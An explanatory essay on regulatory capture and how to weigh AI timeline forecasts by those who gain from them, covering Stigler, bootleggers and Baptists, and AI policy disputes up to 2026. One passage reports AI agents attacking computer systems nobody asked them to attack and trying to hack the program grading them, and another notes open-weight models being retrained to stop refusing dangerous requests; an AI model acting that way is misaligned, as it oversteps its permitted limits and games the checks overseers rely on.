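# Regulatory Capture and AI Timelines: How to Judge Forecasts Made by Those Who Gain From Them

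## What the concern is and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that build advanced AI often forecast that it will soon transform or endanger the world, and some use that forecast to argue for new laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a recent example. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer. He worried that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he called on governments to hold rival companies to a safety measure that Anthropic had just promised to adopt.

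Critics of such proposals suspect that the forecast serves the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Amodei's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". This danger is usually called regulatory capture, meaning a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. It is hard for a legislator's aide, a journalist, a voter or anyone else who has to act on the forecast to judge it, because the people making it know more about the technology than almost anyone else but also gain if others believe them.

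An interested forecaster is someone who gains if others believe a forecast, whether or not it is true. The term is neutral and applies to people on both sides. For example, an investor whose companies would bear the cost of new rules gains when lawmakers think that progress is slow. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture in ways that seem to serve their own interests.

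### Timelines, takeoff and frontier labs

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A short timeline puts that date within a few years. Two people who seem to disagree about dates may only have different levels in mind, since AI that writes most of a company's code and AI that outdoes every expert in every field could arrive many years apart. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

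Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or a few years. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff usually think recursive self-improvement will cause it. In recursive self-improvement, AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, the better AI does that work faster, and the gains compound. Amodei wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

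The length of a timeline and the speed of a takeoff can vary independently. A person might expect human-level AI in 2045 followed by a six-month takeoff, or human-level AI in 2028 followed by twenty years of gradual gains. A short timeline is a reason to legislate soon, while a fast takeoff is a reason to legislate before there are clear signs of it, because a legislature that waited for them would have only months to respond. A forecast of imminent takeoff combines a short timeline with a fast takeoff, so it makes the strongest case for acting now on incomplete evidence.

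Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Lawmakers cannot simply ignore what these companies say. Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that officials know they lack expertise, so they seek it from dominant companies, which have strong incentives to frame problems in ways that favor rules they can easily meet.

### Regulatory capture

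The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry can profit from that power in four main ways: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and help in fixing prices.

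Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, but the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Stigler's explanation for the quotas was that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Other regulators had kept newcomers out more directly. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938, and the federal agency that insured bank deposits had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

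Stigler argues that voters tolerate this because each of them loses little from any one rule and so has little reason to study it, while the affected firms have a lot at stake. Applied to AI, the model predicts that incumbents will welcome rules that are expensive to follow, because small rivals will find them harder to afford.

A rule can have that effect and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory. Peltzman points to the requirement that drug makers prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out. Dickinson describes a related tactic, in which leading technology companies promote their own internal practices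 as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply.

Stigler's theory has well-known limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that its "as a rule" claim goes well beyond the evidence he gave. Within a few years of the article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to explain if regulation exists to protect the firms in those industries. The largest firms also don't always benefit most. Stigler's own figures show that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

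Scholars now use a broader definition. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Both parts are required, so a bad law that no company sought is not capture, and neither is a good law that a company persuaded lawmakers to pass. Wei and colleagues remark that most people who talk about capture in AI have only Stigler's version in mind, in which big companies ask for strict rules. The broader definition also covers rules that industry has made too weak or prevented altogether. It can also cover preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, if the federal law is worse.

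The first part of the definition is hard to apply. Wei and colleagues decline to say which AI policies harm the public interest, since people disagree about what AI regulation is for. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* studied news coverage around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found, in 100 articles, 249 instances that fit known patterns of corporate capture. That count is evidence of industry influence, but whether the public ended up worse off has to be judged policy by policy.

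Forecasts contribute to regulatory capture mainly through agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider at all. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named this mechanism more often than any other. A company can have this influence without drafting any part of a bill. If its forecast persuades a committee to spend the year on runaway AI, the committee has less time for AI in hiring or policing. If a forecast of slow progress persuades the committee that little will change, the committee may not hold hearings.

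### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's model barely accounts for people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, addressed them in 1983. He had joined a White House economic council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that the economists would succeed in removing them.

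Yandle's explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because people bought liquor illegally when the bars were closed. Both groups got what they wanted, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to win a ban.

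R Street, an American think tank, has applied the model to AI, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The model fits AI imperfectly because the head of a frontier lab may be both the believer and the profiteer. In the Sunday story these are different people, so an observer can consider each one's motives separately. Karpf says that Amodei's proposals all favor Anthropic, but he also thinks Amodei's concern is genuine.

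The model also leaves open whether the Baptists were right about drink, since it explains only why a law passed and who profited from it. A bootlegger's support for a bill is a good reason to read it closely for provisions that only a bootlegger would want, but it shouldn't change anyone's view of how much harm alcohol does.

### The argument, step by step

With these terms in hand, the suspicion about AI forecasts can be written out as an argument.

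1. A frontier lab forecasts imminent takeoff.
2. The forecast makes a certain policy look urgent.
3. That policy benefits the lab.
4. Therefore the lab made the forecast, or shaded it, for the sake of that benefit.
5. Therefore listeners should discount the forecast.

The first three steps are matters of fact. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrates the second by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. It contrasts them with the AI industry, whose models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code the leading AI companies use. If that pace holds, a law that takes years to pass will be out of date when it passes.

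The same urgent forecast can support strict licensing, or it can support large subsidies and a hands-off approach so that a country gets the technology first. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* raised concerns about the second response in 2025, warning that officials who accepted the industry's forecasts would become as invested in the promise of AGI as the companies were. An accuser who relies on step 2 therefore has to name the policy, and then show for step 3 that the lab gains from it.

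Companies can also profit from a forecast in ways that don't involve policy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies have made the coming transformation central to their sales pitch for investment. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects all such suspicions but distinguishes three: that warnings advertise how powerful the product is, that they distract from present harms, and that they prepare the ground for regulatory capture. A lab that never obtained a favorable law could still have a reason to exaggerate, so refuting step 3 would answer the charge about capture but not the one about advertising.

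### Benefit, motive and truth

Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and people who make them tend to conflate three claims, none of which entails the next: that the lab benefits from the forecast, that the lab makes the forecast because of that benefit, and that the forecast is false.

An example from Stigler's evidence shows why benefit does not establish motive. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found that the limits were tighter where railroads carried freight over shorter distances. Trucks competed best with trains on short hauls, so it looked as if the railroads had influenced the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation: states with long hauls may have had fewer people, spread more thinly, and heavy trucks are less dangerous on empty roads. The railroads would benefit from the limits under either explanation, so an observer cannot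 tell from the benefit alone which one is true.

Something similar could hold for a frontier lab. Suppose a person comes to believe AI is dangerous and close, founds a company to build it carefully, and then asks for a law requiring the precautions the company already takes. The law would benefit the company by burdening less careful rivals, but the belief came first. Amodei describes Anthropic's history roughly this way. His account could be true, or it could have been true in 2021 and be less true now that the company has shareholders to please, and we can't tell which from a list of who benefits.

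Capture does not require a bad motive. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative. Lobbyists helped write and soften the wording, and large firms could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson allows that everyone involved may have acted in good faith, with businesses pressing for terms they could accept and legislators taking advice from the people who understood the technology.

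A bad motive does not make a statement false. A railroad lobbyist in 1932 who warned that heavy trucks would damage the roads might have cared only about freight revenue, but heavy trucks do damage roads, and Stigler counted that damage among the public's real concerns. Nor does a wrong forecast prove a bad motive, because it may have been an honest mistake. AI has moved quickly, and many honest forecasts have predicted progress too early or too late.

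Step 5 can still hold, because a forecast can deserve a discount without being false. If a lab would have issued the same forecast whether or not takeoff was near, hearing it gives a listener little reason to change their mind. But fully discounting the forecast only returns the listener to the view they held before the lab spoke. It is not evidence that takeoff is far away, so the argument does not justify moving from "they would say that" to "so it isn't true".

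Deciding whether the forecast is sound does not settle whether the policy is good either. Takeoff could be close, and a lab could still use that fact to win a licensing scheme that only three companies can afford. A legislator's aide who accepts the forecast still has to evaluate the bill separately.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Some critics mean only that a lab benefits, while others mean that it is lying, so it helps to know exactly what they allege and how the labs have replied before collecting evidence. Whether a lab benefits is the easiest claim to check. The evidence is in the text of each proposal, what compliance would cost firms of different sizes, and what companies asked lawmakers for, which may differ from what their chief executives write in essays. If a policy turns out to hurt the lab that supports it, there is no need to pursue the capture argument further.

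Motive takes more investigation. It matters whether the forecasters held the same view before they had anything to gain. Alexander cites a 2013 discussion in which Amodei, then outside the technology industry, was already debating the risk. It also matters whether people with no stake agree with the forecasters, whether the forecasts shift when the company's interests do, and whether the company acts on its own warnings even when doing so hurts its interests. The answers determine how much it is reasonable to discount the forecasts.

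Readers have to check a forecaster's claims against evidence that does not depend on the forecaster's word: the results of earlier forecasts, public measurements of AI progress, and, for claims based on unreleased models, the findings of outsiders whom the company allows to examine them. When that evidence is strong, the forecaster's motive hardly matters.

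## Who has made the charge, and how the accused have answered

The accusation has changed with the policy under debate. In 2019 it was about research money, in 2023 about licenses, in 2025 about state laws, and in 2026 about a plan to slow AI down. The accusers have also disagreed about what forecasters are thinking, so a reply that answers one accuser may not answer another.

### *The AI Timelines Scam*

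In July 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jessica Taylor published a blog post titled *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and was criticizing people in that small field. The post starts with an unnamed organization that believed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organization kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help someone build AGI even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's thought this was a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

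Taylor argues that anyone raising money for AI has a reason to shorten the estimate, because a project that promises AI soon can justify a bigger budget than one that promises it in 50 years. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was about ten years away. The European Union later chose his Human Brain Project for funding of up to a billion euros, but there was still no simulated human brain in 2019. Fear of a rival creates a similar pressure, since a government that thinks another country is about to build AI will spend money to build it first.

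Taylor cited Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a precedent for that fear. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year program to build machines that could reason, using many processors in parallel and software based on formal logic. It spent about $400 million. Some Americans warned that Japan was about to overtake their computer industry. A group of American companies then formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the Defense Department started its own large program on intelligent machines. The Japanese project ended in 1992 well short of its goals. The New York Times reported that year that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get more research money from the government.

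The case matches part of the present charge. Experts forecast a breakthrough, the forecast alarmed a government, and the experts' field received the money. But they were forecasting a competitor's success, and they wanted a subsidy, whereas critics of today's labs complain mostly about restrictions. The evidence of motive is also thin, since it consists of what unnamed scientists told a newspaper about their colleagues ten years later. Many of those who gave the warning may have believed it, and the Japanese government believed in the project enough to pay for it.

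Readers of Taylor's post objected first to the word "scam". One reader thought the post failed to distinguish lying from being biased without knowing it. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious the financier Bernie Madoff was of lying to his investors, only that he ran a pyramid scheme. She thought the dynamics were the same whether or not the people involved were aware of them.

The same reader argued that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines. Another said that many AI researchers treated distant dates as the scientifically respectable view because they remembered earlier booms that had ended in disappointment and funding cuts. Taylor agreed that this pressure also existed. A further reader added nonprofits and universities to the list of interested parties, because they sell advice and people want advice about a technology that seems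 both promising and dangerous.

Some readers also defended secrecy, comparing AI researchers to physicists who had good reason not to discuss in public whether an atomic bomb was possible. One proposed a compromise in which forecasters would publish their dates and probabilities and state what share of their case rests on reasons they won't disclose. A legislator could still ask for the same disclosure from a lab that bases its forecast on unreleased models.

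Taylor acknowledged that the post depended on a technical judgment, and that she would have written a very different one, or none, if she had thought the arguments for AGI soon had merit. That judgment looks much weaker now. The 20 years end in 2039, but AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei notes, and few skeptics in 2019 expected that by 2026. The incentives Taylor described were real, but the forecasts they encouraged were closer to the truth than she thought.

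### The licensing dispute of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the critics a specific policy to attack when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above a threshold of capabilities. He also proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Six days later, Altman and two colleagues wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they called for an international body to inspect the most powerful systems.

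A license to operate is the plainest form of what Stigler called control over entry. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also testified at the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Marcus warned the senators that a badly designed regime might do little except burden small companies so heavily that only large ones could comply. Yet he too wanted a new agency, with reviews before the wide release of a model, even though he told the senators that "we're not that close" to AGI (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*). So someone could support Altman's kind of policy without expecting AGI soon, and refuting Altman's forecast would not have been enough to defeat the case for it.

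The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accusation in full that June. He cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers in Yandle's story, who would profit from a government-approved cartel that start-ups and open-source developers could not enter. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he made bold forecasts of his own. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which assumes that AI will soon prevent deaths on a large scale. Lawmakers who believe that forecast have a reason not to regulate the companies his firm invests in.

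In an October post reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told several researchers who had warned about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. He argued that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control people's "entire digital diet".

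LeCun's employer, Meta, had a stake in the matter. Its Llama models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run their trained parameters, and a licensing agency would have had trouble tracking every copy. LeCun had also offered a less sinister explanation for the calls for regulation. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies, which believed that only they could develop AI safely. This is a different accusation from fraud, because people with a superiority complex believe what they say.

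Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and was then backing AI start-ups, agreed with LeCun about the motive. He told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

The accused gave three kinds of answer:

- **Denial.** Hassabis told the broadcaster CNBC that his company was not trying to achieve regulatory capture, as NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports.
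- **Counterexample.** Hinton pointed out that he had left Google earlier that year so that he could speak freely about the danger, which did not fit Ng's theory.
- **Exemption.** Altman and his colleagues had written in May that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build models below a high threshold of capability.

Hinton's answer is good evidence about his own motives, but it doesn't clear Altman. A sincere scientist's warning can still help an executive who has other reasons for repeating it, which was LeCun's complaint about ammunition. The exemption is a more relevant reply, since it would spare most small developers, but its value depends on where the threshold is set and whether it moves. Open-weight models improve every year, so a threshold that is far above them at first may not stay that way for long.

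By the end of the year, companies with opposite interests were in effect making the same accusation. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology leaders who publicly favored regulation but wanted different rules, and were "lobbying hard" for the ones that suited them. Anyone who discounted Altman because he had an interest in licensing had to discount Meta as well, since it had an interest in avoiding licensing.

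### Clark and Sacks, October 2025

The next dispute began when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the text of a speech under the title *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people thinking about AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark room, except that the shapes turn out to be real creatures when the light comes on. He wrote that AI was already improving parts of the next generation of AI, that he expected it to become far more capable, and that he was deeply afraid. He set no date for a takeoff, and his main request was modest. He wanted the public to press AI companies for more information.

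David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and a venture capitalist with investments in the field, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

The underlying dispute was over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, as Sacks wanted. Anthropic had opposed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws and supported SB 53, a California law that the governor had signed two weeks before Clark's essay appeared. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Sacks was partly right, since Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 and comparable laws in New York and Illinois.

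Clark replied that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company would welcome a federal standard. A week later, Amodei issued a formal statement. He pointed out that SB 53 was written to spare companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys".

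The revenue limit is the best of these answers. Under Stigler's model, we would expect a rule that burdens small rivals, and this one left them mostly alone. The rule could still favor Anthropic over other large companies that publish less. The argument about customers is weaker than it sounds. Most start-ups that buy from Anthropic build products on its models, and Anthropic does want them to thrive, but a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor. Hoffman vouched for the company's character, which was not the issue. He also sat on the board of Microsoft, which he praised in the same post.

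Sacks offered no evidence that Clark didn't believe what he had written. The essay would also be an odd way to pursue the strategy Sacks described, since Clark called for more disclosure, which is among the least expensive things a regulator can require of a small company.

### Amodei's two essays of 2026

Anthropic began asking for much more regulation in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had until then asked mainly for transparency because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take. A law written too early, he argued, might have created pointless paperwork while missing them. He now thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules. He wrote that if AI kept improving with computing power as it had for over a decade, it would probably become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within another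 year or two.

He wanted AI regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A qualified third party would test these models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favoritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

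Other labs were taking similar positions. In July, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted a standards body modeled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. He hoped to have it running before the end of the year. Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described critics' worry that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers did not.

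Axios added that the people lobbying hardest for regulation had the most to lose from a slowdown. This supports the critics less than it seems to. A company in that position might ask for rules because it expects them to hurt its rivals more, or because it is worried enough to accept the loss.

September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went beyond testing. Amodei based its warning of a rogue swarm partly on the recent speed-up in AI research and partly on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same disposition could cause a catastrophe.

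Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

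He also wrote that coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason to think the plan was practical, but a critic can object that a cartel would also want an agreement that slows everyone and leaves the leaders in front.

Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, both responded favorably. Their approval counts against the idea that the plan serves only Anthropic, since the heads of two of its largest rivals would have little reason to welcome such a plan. But the plan could still serve the largest labs together at everyone else's expense. Public approval also commits neither man to anything, so it shows little about what either would accept in a statute.

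Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all favor Anthropic. The company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thinks Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He says Amodei consistently asks for the kinds of regulation that give Anthropic an edge, such as making rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already performs, and would revise his proposals if they hindered the company. Karpf would rather see government agencies enforce the law and hold the companies liable for harm than let the industry design its own oversight.

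The claim is most convincing about testing, where rivals would have to take on costs that Anthropic has already paid. An international agreement would restrict Anthropic's own research as well, so it is less obvious what Anthropic in particular would gain from one. The most likely gain is that any limit on speed favors whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Anthropic would lose that advantage if another lab took the lead before then.

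Several critics wanted regulation but did not want AI companies to write it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, focused on coordination between labs. Competitors who agree to limit output may violate antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to organize talks about safety.

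Conservatives made similar accusations. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the labs to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". LaChance's *Mollie Hemingway* (2026) relays the conservative journalist's broader theory that the people behind the alarm want political control after Trump leaves office, including the power to censor and to "keep anybody else out for decades to come". None of Amodei's three steps concerns speech, so Hemingway's theory needs other evidence. The antitrust objection is easier to assess, because readers could check whether the text of an exemption would cover only safety or also prices and products.

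Amodei had expected some of this. In his September essay, he wrote that people had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because it supported regulation, and he replied that the company has tried to put caution before speed. That is only a statement of good intentions. His better answer was to commit Anthropic to the first step immediately, without waiting for a law that would bind its competitors.

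### Hype without a plot

These critics all accuse particular people or companies, but Belsunces Gonçalves, a scholar of technology and society, blames an arrangement that includes investors, journalists and governments, which he calls deep hype. Deep hype promises to transform civilization at some undefined time. Because that promise is nearly impossible to check, it can attract money for years, whereas ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints.

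Venture capital drives the process. Its investors fund companies that have no profits yet, so they choose between stories about the future and encourage founders to promise a lot. AGI makes a good story because nobody has settled what it means. The money pays for real products, and the success of a product such as ChatGPT makes the larger promise more believable. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest private funding round by a start-up until then, with AGI research as a stated purpose. Fear strengthens the story as much as hope does, because a technology that might end the world seems important, and the people building it come to look like its natural guardians.

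Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is always near enough to require investment now, yet far enough away that nobody has to answer for a missed date. He says shifts in forecasts often reflect funding cycles and competition, and he lists several predictions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and Amodei said the same year that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030.

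These are different people talking about different levels of ability, so the list doesn't show that anyone changed their forecast as a funding round approached. Legg's estimate came long before the investment boom. The paper also wrongly places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony. The letter came out in March, and the hearing was in May.

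A more serious weakness is that Belsunces Gonçalves assumes AGI is technically infeasible. On that assumption, every forecast of AGI is an overpromise, whether or not money distorted it. AI's progress since 2025 has made the assumption much harder to defend. The forecasts are not all uncheckable, either. Amodei's warning about a swarm has a deadline in 2027, although he said only that a swarm *could* take over the internet by then, so he would not be strictly refuted if none did.

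The theory is also less impersonal than it sounds, because it makes claims about intent. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the vagueness about AGI's economic value "is no accident" and that people deliberately use hype to gain money and power. Those claims need the same evidence as Sacks's. Only Belsunces Gonçalves's point about funding, that investors reward bold promises and so get more of them, doesn't depend on intent.

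### Deception, self-serving belief and selection

The most serious allegation is deliberate deception, meaning that forecasters say one thing and believe another. This is what Taylor's colleague meant by a lie. An accuser would need evidence of what the forecasters think in private, such as internal messages in which they predict much later dates than in their public essays. None of the accusers described here produced any. Hanley and Rao's "ruse" is a narrower claim about the request for an antitrust exemption. The labs could sincerely believe their forecast and still use it as a pretext for an exemption they don't need.

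Karpf's charge is closer to self-serving belief. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes but thinks commercial ambition has distorted his views. LeCun's remark about a superiority complex is a similar charge. Forecasters can't answer this charge by declaring their sincerity, because the accuser already accepts it. Their record from before and after their view became profitable is a better answer.

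Rewarding bold forecasts can fill an industry's top jobs with people who expect AGI soon, even if nobody lies or engages in wishful thinking. Suppose that a hundred engineers sincerely disagree, by decades, about when AGI will arrive. Those who expect it within five years are more likely to start AI companies, investors are more likely to fund them, and reporters are more likely to call them. Those who expect it in 2060 mostly work on other things. A decade later, the heads of the leading labs all forecast AGI soon, although none of them has changed their mind or misrepresented their views. A legislator could learn very little from their agreement, because people with that opinion would have come to lead the industry whether or not they were right.

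Hinton's resignation and Amodei's early interest in AI risk are reasonable evidence against deception, but not against this last possibility, which assumes the forecasters were sincere all along. A legislator worried about it should consult people whose careers did not depend on their timelines. This also excludes some skeptics. A venture firm that profits from light regulation is likely to promote partners who think the danger is remote, and those partners can be just as sincere.

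## Working out who gains from each policy

Working out whether a lab benefits from a policy takes four steps and little technical knowledge.

1. Name the policy precisely enough that a company could tell whether it was complying. "AI regulation" is too vague to benefit anyone in particular.
2. Trace how the policy changes costs and competition. Some rules make companies spend money, some make them wait, and some take products off the market.
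3. List the winners and losers, including customers, suppliers and taxpayers.
4. Ask whether the forecaster gains more than its rivals do.

The most important step in judging a charge of capture is to compare a rule's effect on a lab with its effect on the lab's rivals. A rule that costs a lab money can still help the lab if it costs rivals more. A rule that helps every AI company equally may be bad for the public, but it doesn't keep competitors out of the market.

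Who gains from a policy also depends on what the law would otherwise be. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws. A lab that has to follow several state laws might gain from a strict federal rule that replaced them. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked Senate leaders in a letter not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. An aide who compared the draft only with no law at all would miss what companies gain from the override.

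### Six policies compared

The table applies these steps to six policies that people often defend with forecasts about AI. "Leading lab" means an American company that sells access to one of the best models and keeps its parameters private.

| Policy | Gain to a leading lab | Cost to the lab | Others who gain or lose | Public-interest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing or licensing | Smaller rivals face costs that it can easily afford | Fees, delays and the risk that the government blocks a model | Small developers lose unless exempt; testing firms gain | Companies would otherwise judge the safety of their own products |
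| Limits on open-weight models | Fewer free alternatives to its paid products | Less outside research to learn from; limits on any open models of its own | Meta, universities and many start-ups lose | Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it |
| Chip export controls | Chinese rivals have less computing power | Small at first, but China may retaliate | Nvidia loses sales; Chinese chipmakers gain customers | Hostile governments get powerful AI later |
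| Antitrust exemption for safety | Freedom to share warnings and agree on delays | It must notify the government and be ready to prove its purpose | Customers may wait longer or pay more | Rivals can take precautions that none would take alone |
| Industry-wide slowdown | Possibly a longer lead and less pressure to spend | Later revenue; companies outside the agreement may catch up | Chipmakers lose orders; customers wait | More time for safety research and legislation |
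| Public support for energy and data centers | Cheaper power and faster construction | Local opposition; conditions on the aid | Utilities, builders and chipmakers gain; taxpayers or electricity customers may pay | Economic growth and a domestic industry |

AI safety rules may be unusually easy to capture. Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) gives three reasons: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold most of the power. High stakes can make anyone who questions a safety rule look reckless. Metcalf notes that 62 to 79 percent of people surveyed support regulating AI. He argues that the design of the rules matters as much as their goals, and he finds several existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate.

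Companies could exploit the same conditions to weaken or stop a rule. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly about capture that leads to weak AI rules, rules with skewed priorities, or no rules.

A lab's commercial interest is hardest to separate from the safety argument when a policy affects open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. His testing rule would cover closed models too, but it would burden open ones more, because their developers have to get the model right before release, while a company with a closed model can monitor its use and fix or withdraw it later.

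There is also a safety argument for limiting open-weight models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that users can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. It cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking ability in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. As the lag shrinks, open-weight models become both stronger competitors and more dangerous, so a lab that wants limits on them could have either reason. A limit that applied only in the United States would burden American developers while Chinese labs kept releasing their models to everyone.

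Export controls give an American lab little advantage over its American rivals, because all of them benefit from weaker Chinese competition. The controls can also hurt a lab. Just Security reports that the government imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days.

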